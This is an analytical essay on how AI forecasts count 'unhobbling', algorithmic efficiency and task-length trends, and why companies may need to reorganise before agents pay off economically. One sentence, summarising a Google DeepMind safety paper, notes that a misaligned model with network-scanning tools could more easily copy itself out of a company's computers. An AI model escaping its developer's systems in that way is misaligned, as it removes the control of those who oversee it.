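The best argument for treating unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency as a single category is that developers keep moving gains from one to the other. Among improvements in data, Byrnes lists training a model on answers that another model reached by thinking for longer. The same insight can then count as unhobbling when a model first reasons its way to an answer, and as efficiency a year later, when a smaller model has learned to give the answer directly. A forecaster who uses a single rate of progress, measured from finished models, counts that insight once, whichever category it falls under. A single category also suits most readers of forecasts, who care about what the finished systems can do and not about where the improvement came from.

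But a merged rate doesn't show how much compute it takes to use the improvement. Scher's figures leave out inference compute, so a model that needs 30 times as many tokens to reach a score looks as efficient as one that answers at once. He considers this a minor problem because running a model on one task usually takes little compute. That may be true for someone worried about a single dangerous task, but it is a poor assumption for a company that wants to run thousands of AI remote workers all day.

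The argument for two categories is that base models and finished models have improved on different schedules. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text while its products got much better, and in 2026 the base models improved very quickly. A single rate fitted to the earlier period would not have shown which trend was likely to continue. The two kinds of progress also have different limits, since better pretraining needs more chips, more text or new methods, whereas reasoning training needs problems that a computer can check and a model that can already solve some of them.

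Separate categories for algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling are more useful for a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, but only if the efficiency figure comes from base models. Few outsiders have such figures for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, but these don't give a rate of efficiency without the compute behind them. Forecasters who have only benchmark scores and estimates of training compute should use one category, and count unhobbling separately only if they can name a gain from something the benchmarks didn't allow.

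## How later forecasts treat the category

Forecasters since 2024 have dealt with unhobbling in three main ways. Some give it a separate term in their models, others treat it as part of software progress, and METR extrapolates the length of task that AI agents can complete instead of counting inputs. Because of this choice, two forecasters who agree on every growth rate can still make predictions that are years apart.

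### A term of its own

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put a yearly rate on unhobbling. They estimate that training compute for leading models grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Post-training enhancements then improve the models as much as another tripling of compute would:

4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

The forecast gives a more cautious total of "more than 30x". At 40-fold a year, effective compute would grow by Aschenbrenner's 5 orders of magnitude in 3.1 years, or in 4.4 years without the last factor.

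MacAskill and Moorhouse's extra factor doesn't double-count any gains, because their efficiency figure comes from Ho and colleagues' study of pretraining losses. But the evidence for the factor is thin, because it is an informal estimate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The two call it "purported" at one point. SaferAI estimated the same kind of gain at about tenfold a year.

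MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume the rate held in the past, though nobody measured it then. GPT-4 came out 2.75 years after GPT-3, so they multiply their estimate of the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by about 20 (3^2.75). This raises the estimate from between 100,000-fold and a million-fold to nearly ten million-fold.

Their other use of the factor is harder to defend. They estimate that the number of AI workers the world could run at a fixed level of ability grows 25-fold a year, because models become 10 times more efficient to run and the supply of chips to run them grows 2.5-fold. They say post-training enhancements would raise that to 75-fold. But they also note that many of these enhancements work by using more inference compute. If a technique makes each worker better but requires ten times as much compute to run it, the same chips can run fewer workers.

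The table of ten-year projections in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has rows for training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute, but none for post-training enhancements.

Benjamin Todd also keeps unhobbling separate in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he published for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He lists four drivers of progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking, and agent scaffolding. Aschenbrenner would call the last three unhobbling. Todd gives a multiplier only for pretraining, which is 12 a year (4 for compute times 3 for efficiency). If that trend holds, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028. Todd adds that pretraining has lately grown more slowly because developers found better uses for their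 chips.

Todd has no numbers for the other drivers, so he uses them mainly as reasons to expect existing trends in AI performance to continue. He says that when one driver starts to give diminishing returns, researchers look for another, and that they have found one every year or two. He expects at least one more by 2030, perhaps a way for models to keep learning after training. The pattern is real but consists of only a few cases. Todd attributes it to rapid growth in chips and researchers, which he expects to slow around 2030.

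### Part of software progress

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation could affect the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, and both increase a single stock of effective compute. The model treats pretraining, reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning as one continuous training run. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. The treatment of software suits unhobbling fairly well, since a new scaffold works on old chips as soon as it is released.

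Epoch AI does give longer thinking a term of its own. If a model can make use of ι times the usual inference compute, its capability is equivalent to:

training compute × ι^(1/m)

The exponent reflects how compute used for thinking trades off against training compute, with m between 1 and 2. In Epoch AI's example, the largest training run uses 10³⁰ operations, the model uses 100 times as much compute for thinking (ι = 100), and m is 2. The model then performs like one trained with 10³¹ operations, so 100 times the thinking compute has the same effect as 10 times the training compute. The simulation still includes the cost of the extra compute for each task.

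Epoch AI caps the term ι because it relies on the 2023 finding that most techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference. Once ι reaches its maximum, longer thinking adds nothing further, so it contributes a one-time gain. A fixed maximum already looks dated, since newer models have generally been able to use more tokens than older ones. If training keeps raising the maximum, longer thinking contributes to growth every year.

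The model has no term for tools, memory or permissions. The share of work that AI can automate depends only on training compute and inference compute, so the model can't represent a chatbot that has expert knowledge but can't do a job well because its memory is poor. Users can approximate this limitation by raising the amount of compute required for full automation, but then only more compute can overcome it.

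*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the drivers of progress. It considers it plausible that all three will keep growing at their recent rates until 2030. It includes tool use and scaffolding in what it calls the current paradigm but gives no growth rate for them. They matter more in its discussion of risk, which points out that a misaligned model could copy itself out of a company's computers more easily if it had tools for scanning networks.

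The same paper assumes that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in general ability while compute and research effort grow gradually. Unhobbling could clearly violate this assumption, since giving an existing model a new tool or permission takes almost no compute. So far the assumption has mostly held, because developers had to train models for years before they could use even a mouse and keyboard well.

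Official surveys treat the category in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency and separately describes post-training enhancements, which even developers with few resources could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for efficiency and adds that longer thinking brings further gains. Neither report gives a rate for post-training enhancements or longer thinking.

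*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a sixfold rate from a study of efficiency across benchmarks. Because this rate comes from benchmark scores, it probably already includes some unhobbling.

| Forecast | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Post-training, tools and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 4.5x | 3x | Another 3x a year |
| 80,000 Hours | 4x | 3x | Separate drivers without numbers |
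| *GATE* | Depends on investment | Depends on research spending | Post-training counts as training; capped term for thinking; none for tools |
| Shah and colleagues | 4x | 2.8x | No rate |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 4x | 6x | Probably partly inside the 6x |

Even when every gain is counted as efficiency, the rate at which efficiency grows remains uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. If compute also grew 4x a year, effective compute would grow between 12x and 240x a year, and an increase of five orders of magnitude would take between 2.1 and 4.6 years.

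### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's time horizon needs none of these rates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take around 30 hours.
2. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the successful ones took.
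3. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted the tasks, each in a scaffold.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls. Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long as their horizons for 50% success, which implies a k of about 0.86. By this formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, would complete 80% of 10-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person a little over four hours.

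The formula doesn't depend on how the agent was built. A bigger training run, more reinforcement learning, longer thinking or a better scaffold can all raise h, and the same improvement in performance raises it by the same amount whatever the source. So a forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon can't leave out a source of progress that helps with these tasks, or count it twice. Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability, but these describe what improved without showing whether the improvement came from compute, efficiency or unhobbling.

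The tasks limit which kinds of unhobbling can affect the score. An agent can complete all of them by editing text through a command line, so learning to operate a spreadsheet with a mouse would hardly change its result. The tasks also mostly leave out the onboarding problem, because the people METR timed were new to the work too. When Kwa and colleagues looked at fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An agent that matches a contractor on a three-hour job may therefore only be doing what an experienced employee could do in 10 to 36 minutes.

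From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues calculated that agents would reach a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. According to 80,000 Hours, the time horizon has doubled every four months since 2024, and the best models had passed 16 hours by September 2026. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, so agents would reach 167 hours around November 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or around September 2028 if each takes seven.

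The time horizon doesn't show why progress sped up, so a forecaster who set out to avoid attributing progress to particular causes still has to do so to choose between those dates. Todd notes that reinforcement learning was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total. If its rapid growth caused the speed-up, the slower pace should return. If something repeatable caused it, such as longer thinking or better training for agents, the faster pace could last.

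The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has extrapolated programmers' productivity instead. Todd reports its estimate that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. If the trend continues, they would be 20 times as productive in 2028, enough to speed up AI research noticeably. This measure also includes unhobbling without separating it, because a programmer's productivity depends on the whole AI product. The speed-up is hard to measure, though, and Anthropic's employees put their own in coding at four times. The project's forecasters expect an AI that can fully automate coding between about 2027 and 2030, and one better than experts at almost all intellectual work one to three years later.

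### Same inputs, different dates

Suppose that at the start of 2027 AI agents need 3 more OOMs of effective compute to become drop-in remote workers. Three forecasters all expect training compute and algorithmic efficiency to each add 0.5 OOMs per year, and all have read that unhobbling added 0.5 OOMs last year. The first expects unhobbling to add the same amount every year. The second expects one more gain of that size immediately and none after that. The third thinks the algorithmic efficiency figure already includes unhobbling. The last column repeats the calculation for a gap of 6 OOMs.

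| Treatment of unhobbling | Calculation for 3 OOMs | Date for 3 OOMs | Date for 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yearly multiplier | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 years | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 |
| One-off jump | (3 − 0.5) ÷ 1 = 2.5 years | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Part of efficiency | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years | Start of 2030 | Start of 2033 |

The estimates differ by one year for the smaller gap and two years for the larger one. The estimate for a one-off jump falls halfway between the other two for the smaller gap, but is closer to the third row for the larger one, because a single gain covers a smaller share of a larger gap.

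Aschenbrenner's own view doesn't fit any of these rows, because he thought a remote worker required both more effective compute and the removal of particular handicaps. If both are required, they can't be added together, and the remote worker arrives only when the last requirement is met. If there is enough effective compute in 2029 but agents can't learn on the job until 2032, the remote worker arrives in 2032, however many OOMs anyone assigns to memory. A forecast of this kind needs a date for each handicap. Those dates are much harder to extrapolate than compute, which may be why forecasters have preferred multipliers.

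### The five handicaps in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, about a year from now, but readers can already check how much progress developers have made on each of the handicaps he named.

| Handicap in 2024 | State in December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without thinking first | Reasoning models think at length before they answer | Removed |
| Can barely use a computer | 86% on OSWorld's short tasks, but under half of tasks that take a person an hour or two | Removed for short tasks |
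| Can handle only short exchanges | Half of software tasks that take a person 16 hours | Much reduced |
| Has no long-term memory | Keeps notes and searches old sessions | Worked around |
| Doesn't know the user or the company | Reads files and connected accounts, but learns little from experience | Partly removed |

Aschenbrenner's clearest success is his forecast about thinking time. He hoped models would use millions of tokens, and OpenAI's models have since produced over 100 billion on a single famous mathematics problem. 80,000 Hours equates this to about a thousand years of thought, although the models probably did much of it in parallel. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger scored the whole essay series on evidence up to May 2026 and credited him with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist. That is a little generous, since he had worked at OpenAI until a few months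 before it announced o1. The blogger acknowledges that he may have had inside knowledge but argues that even the laboratories hadn't yet agreed on the idea. The blogger also found that most of the technical predictions had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones had failed.

The blogger also counts Aschenbrenner's prediction about GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model scored about 60% when he wrote, and he expected models to master the benchmark within "the next generation or two". Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 94.3%. Much of that gain came with o1, which added reasoning to a model like GPT-4o, so his prediction came true partly through unhobbling. The score doesn't separate that contribution from the effect of larger or more efficient training, so it isn't clear support for the half of his forecast about effective compute.

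It is least clear whether agents will handle longer projects by the deadline. The week-long project in Aschenbrenner's example is about 40 hours of work, and an employer would want an agent to succeed at it more than half the time. Todd estimates that, as of September 2026, the best models can complete tasks about three hours long with 80% reliability. Going from 3 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings. If the length doubles every four months, agents would reach 40 hours in December 2027, just within the deadline. At the older pace, they would reach it in November 2028. Both dates are for well-defined software tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier ones of the same length.

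He was least accurate about memory and onboarding, where a very long context window has not been enough. An agent can now read a company's documents on its first day, but it still doesn't get much better at the job over the next month. Neither the time horizon nor any of the multipliers would measure that improvement if it happened.

On the job he cared about most, AI researcher or engineer, Todd reports that OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern.

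## Why better agents may still need reorganized workplaces

An agent that can do a job produces no economic value until a company uses it, and companies have often taken decades to use a new technology well. Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in remote worker to be an exception, and thought its arrival might cause a "sonic boom", a sudden jump in the economic value AI produces.

### The sonic boom

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that models that fall short of an AI remote worker are awkward to use, so a company has to change its workflows and build software around them. He calls this work "schlep", as Cotra and Piper did. A remote worker would need far less of it because it could read the company's documents and use the same programs as everyone else. He argues that if the schlep takes longer than the remaining unhobbling, the remote worker will arrive before companies have got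 much out of the earlier models.

Suppose an insurer could save $1 million a year by letting today's model handle simple claims, but would first need three years to rebuild its claims system around the model. Two years into the rebuild, a developer releases an AI remote worker that can handle the same claims after a month of onboarding. The insurer's savings jump from nothing to $1 million a year almost at once, even if models improved steadily throughout. A manager who expected this might never start the rebuild, which would make the jump even sharper.

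Aschenbrenner calls it plausible that the jump will be "somewhat discontinuous", and he grants that regulation or social choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

The argument also holds only if the remote worker becomes good enough for many jobs at about the same time, which looks doubtful. Developers have removed some of the handicaps he listed and only worked around others, so an agent may be ready for a job made up of short, checkable tasks years before it is ready for one that depends on knowing the customers. If 1,000 occupations each have a sudden jump, but the dates are spread evenly over ten years, 100 jump each year and the total rises fairly smoothly.

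### Motors in old factories

Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the idea in 1995 and gave such technologies three features: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they lead their users to invent things of their own. They wrote that these technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

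The users' inventions are called complementary because they and the technology make each other more valuable. A better chip makes designing devices around it more worthwhile, and those devices make the chip more valuable. On this account, most of the value of a general-purpose technology comes from work its developers don't do.

The standard example, made famous by the economic historian Paul David in 1990, is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners who bought motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, with each section driving a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, fitted into the existing building and left the work largely unchanged.

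The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through, and could change one department without shutting down the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy saved by electric drive mattered less than the extra output manufacturers got from their capital and labor.

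American manufacturers waited about three decades for that output. During that time, output per unit of capital and labor grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause, since separate inventions would have helped only some industries.

A drop-in remote worker is like an electric motor attached to a factory's old drive shaft. It is easy to install because the rest of the workplace stays the same, but for that reason it may miss the biggest gains. Suppose an application takes ten days to process, with two days for an employee's analysis and eight spent waiting for approvals and missing documents. An agent that does the analysis instantly cuts the total to eight days. To cut it to one day, the company has to change who approves what.

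However, simply swapping an employee for an agent could be worth much more than swapping an engine for a motor was. The motor saved mainly energy, while an agent would save wages, which are the largest cost in most offices. A company could therefore save a great deal of money even if it left its ten-day process unchanged.

The delay in electrification also had causes that may not recur. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, and owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. David and Wright think the productivity surge came from the new factories and the new labor market together. Their history is good evidence that reorganization matters, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how many years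 reorganization takes.

### Investment that the accounts leave out

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such puzzles come partly from how statisticians count investment. A company's accounts record spending on machines as an investment, but when employees spend months redesigning procedures or learning a new system, the accounts mostly record their wages as a cost and leave out what they built.

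Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. In the first year of its AI project, ten of them work on the reorganization instead of serving customers. From the second year on, all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new procedures add $300,000 a year.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Recorded output | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.3 million |
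| Unrecorded investment, at cost | 0 | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Recorded output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $103,000 |
| Output per employee with the investment included | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 14%. With the investment included, productivity stays level and then rises by 3%, which is the return on the $1 million the company spent earlier. On a graph, the error in the official figures falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

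Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment of real companies. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may be what they think its software, training and procedures are worth. In the version published in 2021, the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after adjusting for the intangible investment that goes with computer hardware and software.

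For AI, they offered only a rough calculation. Annual US economic growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, which comes to about $107 billion a year in a $19.5 trillion economy. Recorded corporate spending on AI was $26 to $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to explain the whole shortfall. They considered that ratio plausible because an earlier study had found that investors valued a dollar of computer equipment at up to about $12. But they thought AI spending before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slowdown in those years.

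The method relies on investors being right. If they overvalue AI companies, the method will count hidden assets that don't exist. But without a measurement of this kind, the idea is hard to refute, because low productivity can be explained as investment and high productivity as the payoff.

The J-curve makes a sonic boom harder to recognize. A sudden rise in recorded productivity could come from a new kind of agent or from companies finishing years of reorganization around the agents they already had. Recorded productivity in the years before the rise might indicate which happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a technology that required no investment in reorganization would raise recorded output immediately, so a true drop-in worker should cause no dip.

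### One bill, counted as progress and as cost

Suppose the insurer spends $200,000 to make an agent useful. Its engineers connect the agent to the claims database, write down rules that experienced staff know by heart, and add a check on large payments. The agent then handles 70% of claims correctly, up from 40%, with no change to the model.

Forecasters could reasonably call this unhobbling, since the agent gained tools, context and scaffolding, all on Aschenbrenner's list, and economists could equally call it complementary investment, since a user spent money adapting its business to a general-purpose technology. Aschenbrenner puts this kind of work in both categories. He counts a model's ignorance of the company as a handicap to remove, but when he describes the sonic boom, he treats building the infrastructure to integrate a model as schlep, which he contrasts with unhobbling.

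Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that when companies get AI through a cloud subscription, the national accounts may record the payment as a running cost, even where the AI does the same work as software that would count as an investment if the company owned it. The insurer's $200,000 could therefore appear as AI progress in a forecast, as adoption cost in an economic study, and as either investment or an ordinary expense in the national accounts.

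One practical test for separating AI progress from workplace reorganization is whether the next customer has to pay for the improvement again. If a developer trains its model to navigate an unfamiliar database, every customer gets the improvement with the next release, so it makes sense to count it as AI progress. The insurer's written rules help only the insurer. If 10,000 companies each have to spend $200,000 on their own rules, the total is $2 billion, however good the model is.

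Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. A forecaster who treats 70% as what "AI can do" and assumes companies can adopt it for the price of a subscription counts the benefit of the $200,000 but not the cost. An economist who treats the whole $200,000 as an adoption cost may project today's costs too far into the future. Developers have already trained models to do much of what prompts and scaffolds once did, and further training could replace some of the insurer's work in the same way.

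### Whether agents can do the reorganizing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

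Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether the trials themselves could be faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Many people don't consider this because they assume either that superintelligence will remove such obstacles or that the obstacles are fixed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that somebody has to work on the institutions as well as the models, not that change has to be slow.

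Their essay announces a new research organization and states its premises without trying to prove them. The best argument against those premises is that AI can help with its own adoption, whereas an earlier general-purpose technology like the electric motor could not draw up plans for a new factory. An agent can read a company's procedures, write the software that connects two databases, and test a new workflow on last year's cases. Aschenbrenner goes furthest and expects automated AI engineers to solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

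Bontadini and colleagues give this reply some support from economics. They describe coordination as a task in its own right, which consists of assigning, checking and adjusting other tasks. Companies already hand parts of it to consultants and software vendors, and AI systems could take over more. If so, the cost of reorganizing would fall as agents improve, and future delays would be shorter than past ones.

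In their model, though, the two sides move at different speeds. Companies that produce AI can use it to make better AI, which lowers the price for everyone else. Companies that buy it have to build up new procedures and skills before they can use it well. This process also reinforces itself, but more slowly, which leaves a lasting gap between what is available and what customers use.

How far agents can close that gap depends on the obstacles a company faces. The cost of writing software for old systems should fall quickly, because agents are best at programming. Other obstacles have little to do with intelligence. An agent can draft a new approval process, but the managers who would lose their approval power have to agree to it. It can plan a drug trial, but a trial that checks whether patients are still healthy after two years takes at least two years. Someone also has to first give the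 agent access to the systems it is supposed to reorganize, which is a harder decision while agents still fail at many long computer tasks.

New companies may be able to avoid much of the reorganization that established companies face. In the 1920s, manufacturers switched to unit drive largely when they built new plants, where there were no old shafts to work around. Similarly, a firm that starts out with agents has no old approval process to defend. It still needs licenses and customers, though, and in many industries it would have to win those customers from established companies.

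### What companies report

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 found that companies had widely adopted AI but did not use it much. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

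One reason may be that the executives used AI for so little of their work. More than two-thirds of them used it regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Better models can't raise that limit unless people also use them for more of their work or let the models work alone.

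The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4% on average, output up by 0.8% and employment down by 0.7%. Those changes would be real, but far short of a sudden jump. The executives could easily be wrong, though, and few people plan for sudden jumps.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers. They describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms, and mostly limited to buying subscriptions. One would expect this pattern if companies had bought AI tools without reorganizing work around them. But in the March version, they also report gains in labor productivity, which vary by industry.

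The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If one firm in ten gains 10% and the other nine gain nothing, the average gain is 1%, even though nine in ten executives would truthfully report no effect. The surveys also used different questions and different samples of firms.

US labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the economist Philip Luck argues that most of this acceleration has little to do with AI. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. They then let their workforces grow more slowly while output kept growing at its earlier pace, so output per hour rose.

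Luck tested this by comparing industries on six measures of their exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of the measures predicted where growth in working hours slowed most after 2022 or where productivity sped up through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's separate productivity measure, which adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

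This is strong evidence against a large effect on whole industries by 2024, but much weaker evidence about agents, because Luck's industry data end before capable agents arrived. He also allows for the J-curve, saying that slower growth in recorded capital is hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless the accounts badly mismeasure intangible investment. But a large hidden investment should have lowered recorded productivity most in the industries that use AI most, and he found no such pattern.

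Productivity may be growing much faster at companies that make software than at those that buy it. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own forthcoming estimate that producing and using software accounted for about half of US labor productivity growth. Software-producing industries make up about 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity, or output relative to labor and capital combined. These figures don't contradict Luck, because software covers far more than AI, but they fit a pattern of rapid gains among producers and slow ones among users.

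Some of the gap between benchmark scores and business results also comes from the models themselves. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents. If a company's work is mostly open-ended, reorganizing around today's agents won't help much, and Aschenbrenner would be right that the agents need further unhobbling.

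None of this evidence covers the always-on agents that Meta and OpenAI released in September 2026. The four-country survey in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* ran between November 2025 and January 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues had their American results by March. Both surveys covered AI in general, so they count a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions together with one that has handed whole jobs to agents.

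The small gains so far fit either view, because Aschenbrenner expected little from models that fall short of a remote worker, and the economists expected little before companies reorganize. A better test would be to give the same new agent to two groups of similar companies and help only one group redesign its work. If the companies that changed nothing gained almost as much as the others, the agent could fairly be called "drop-in".
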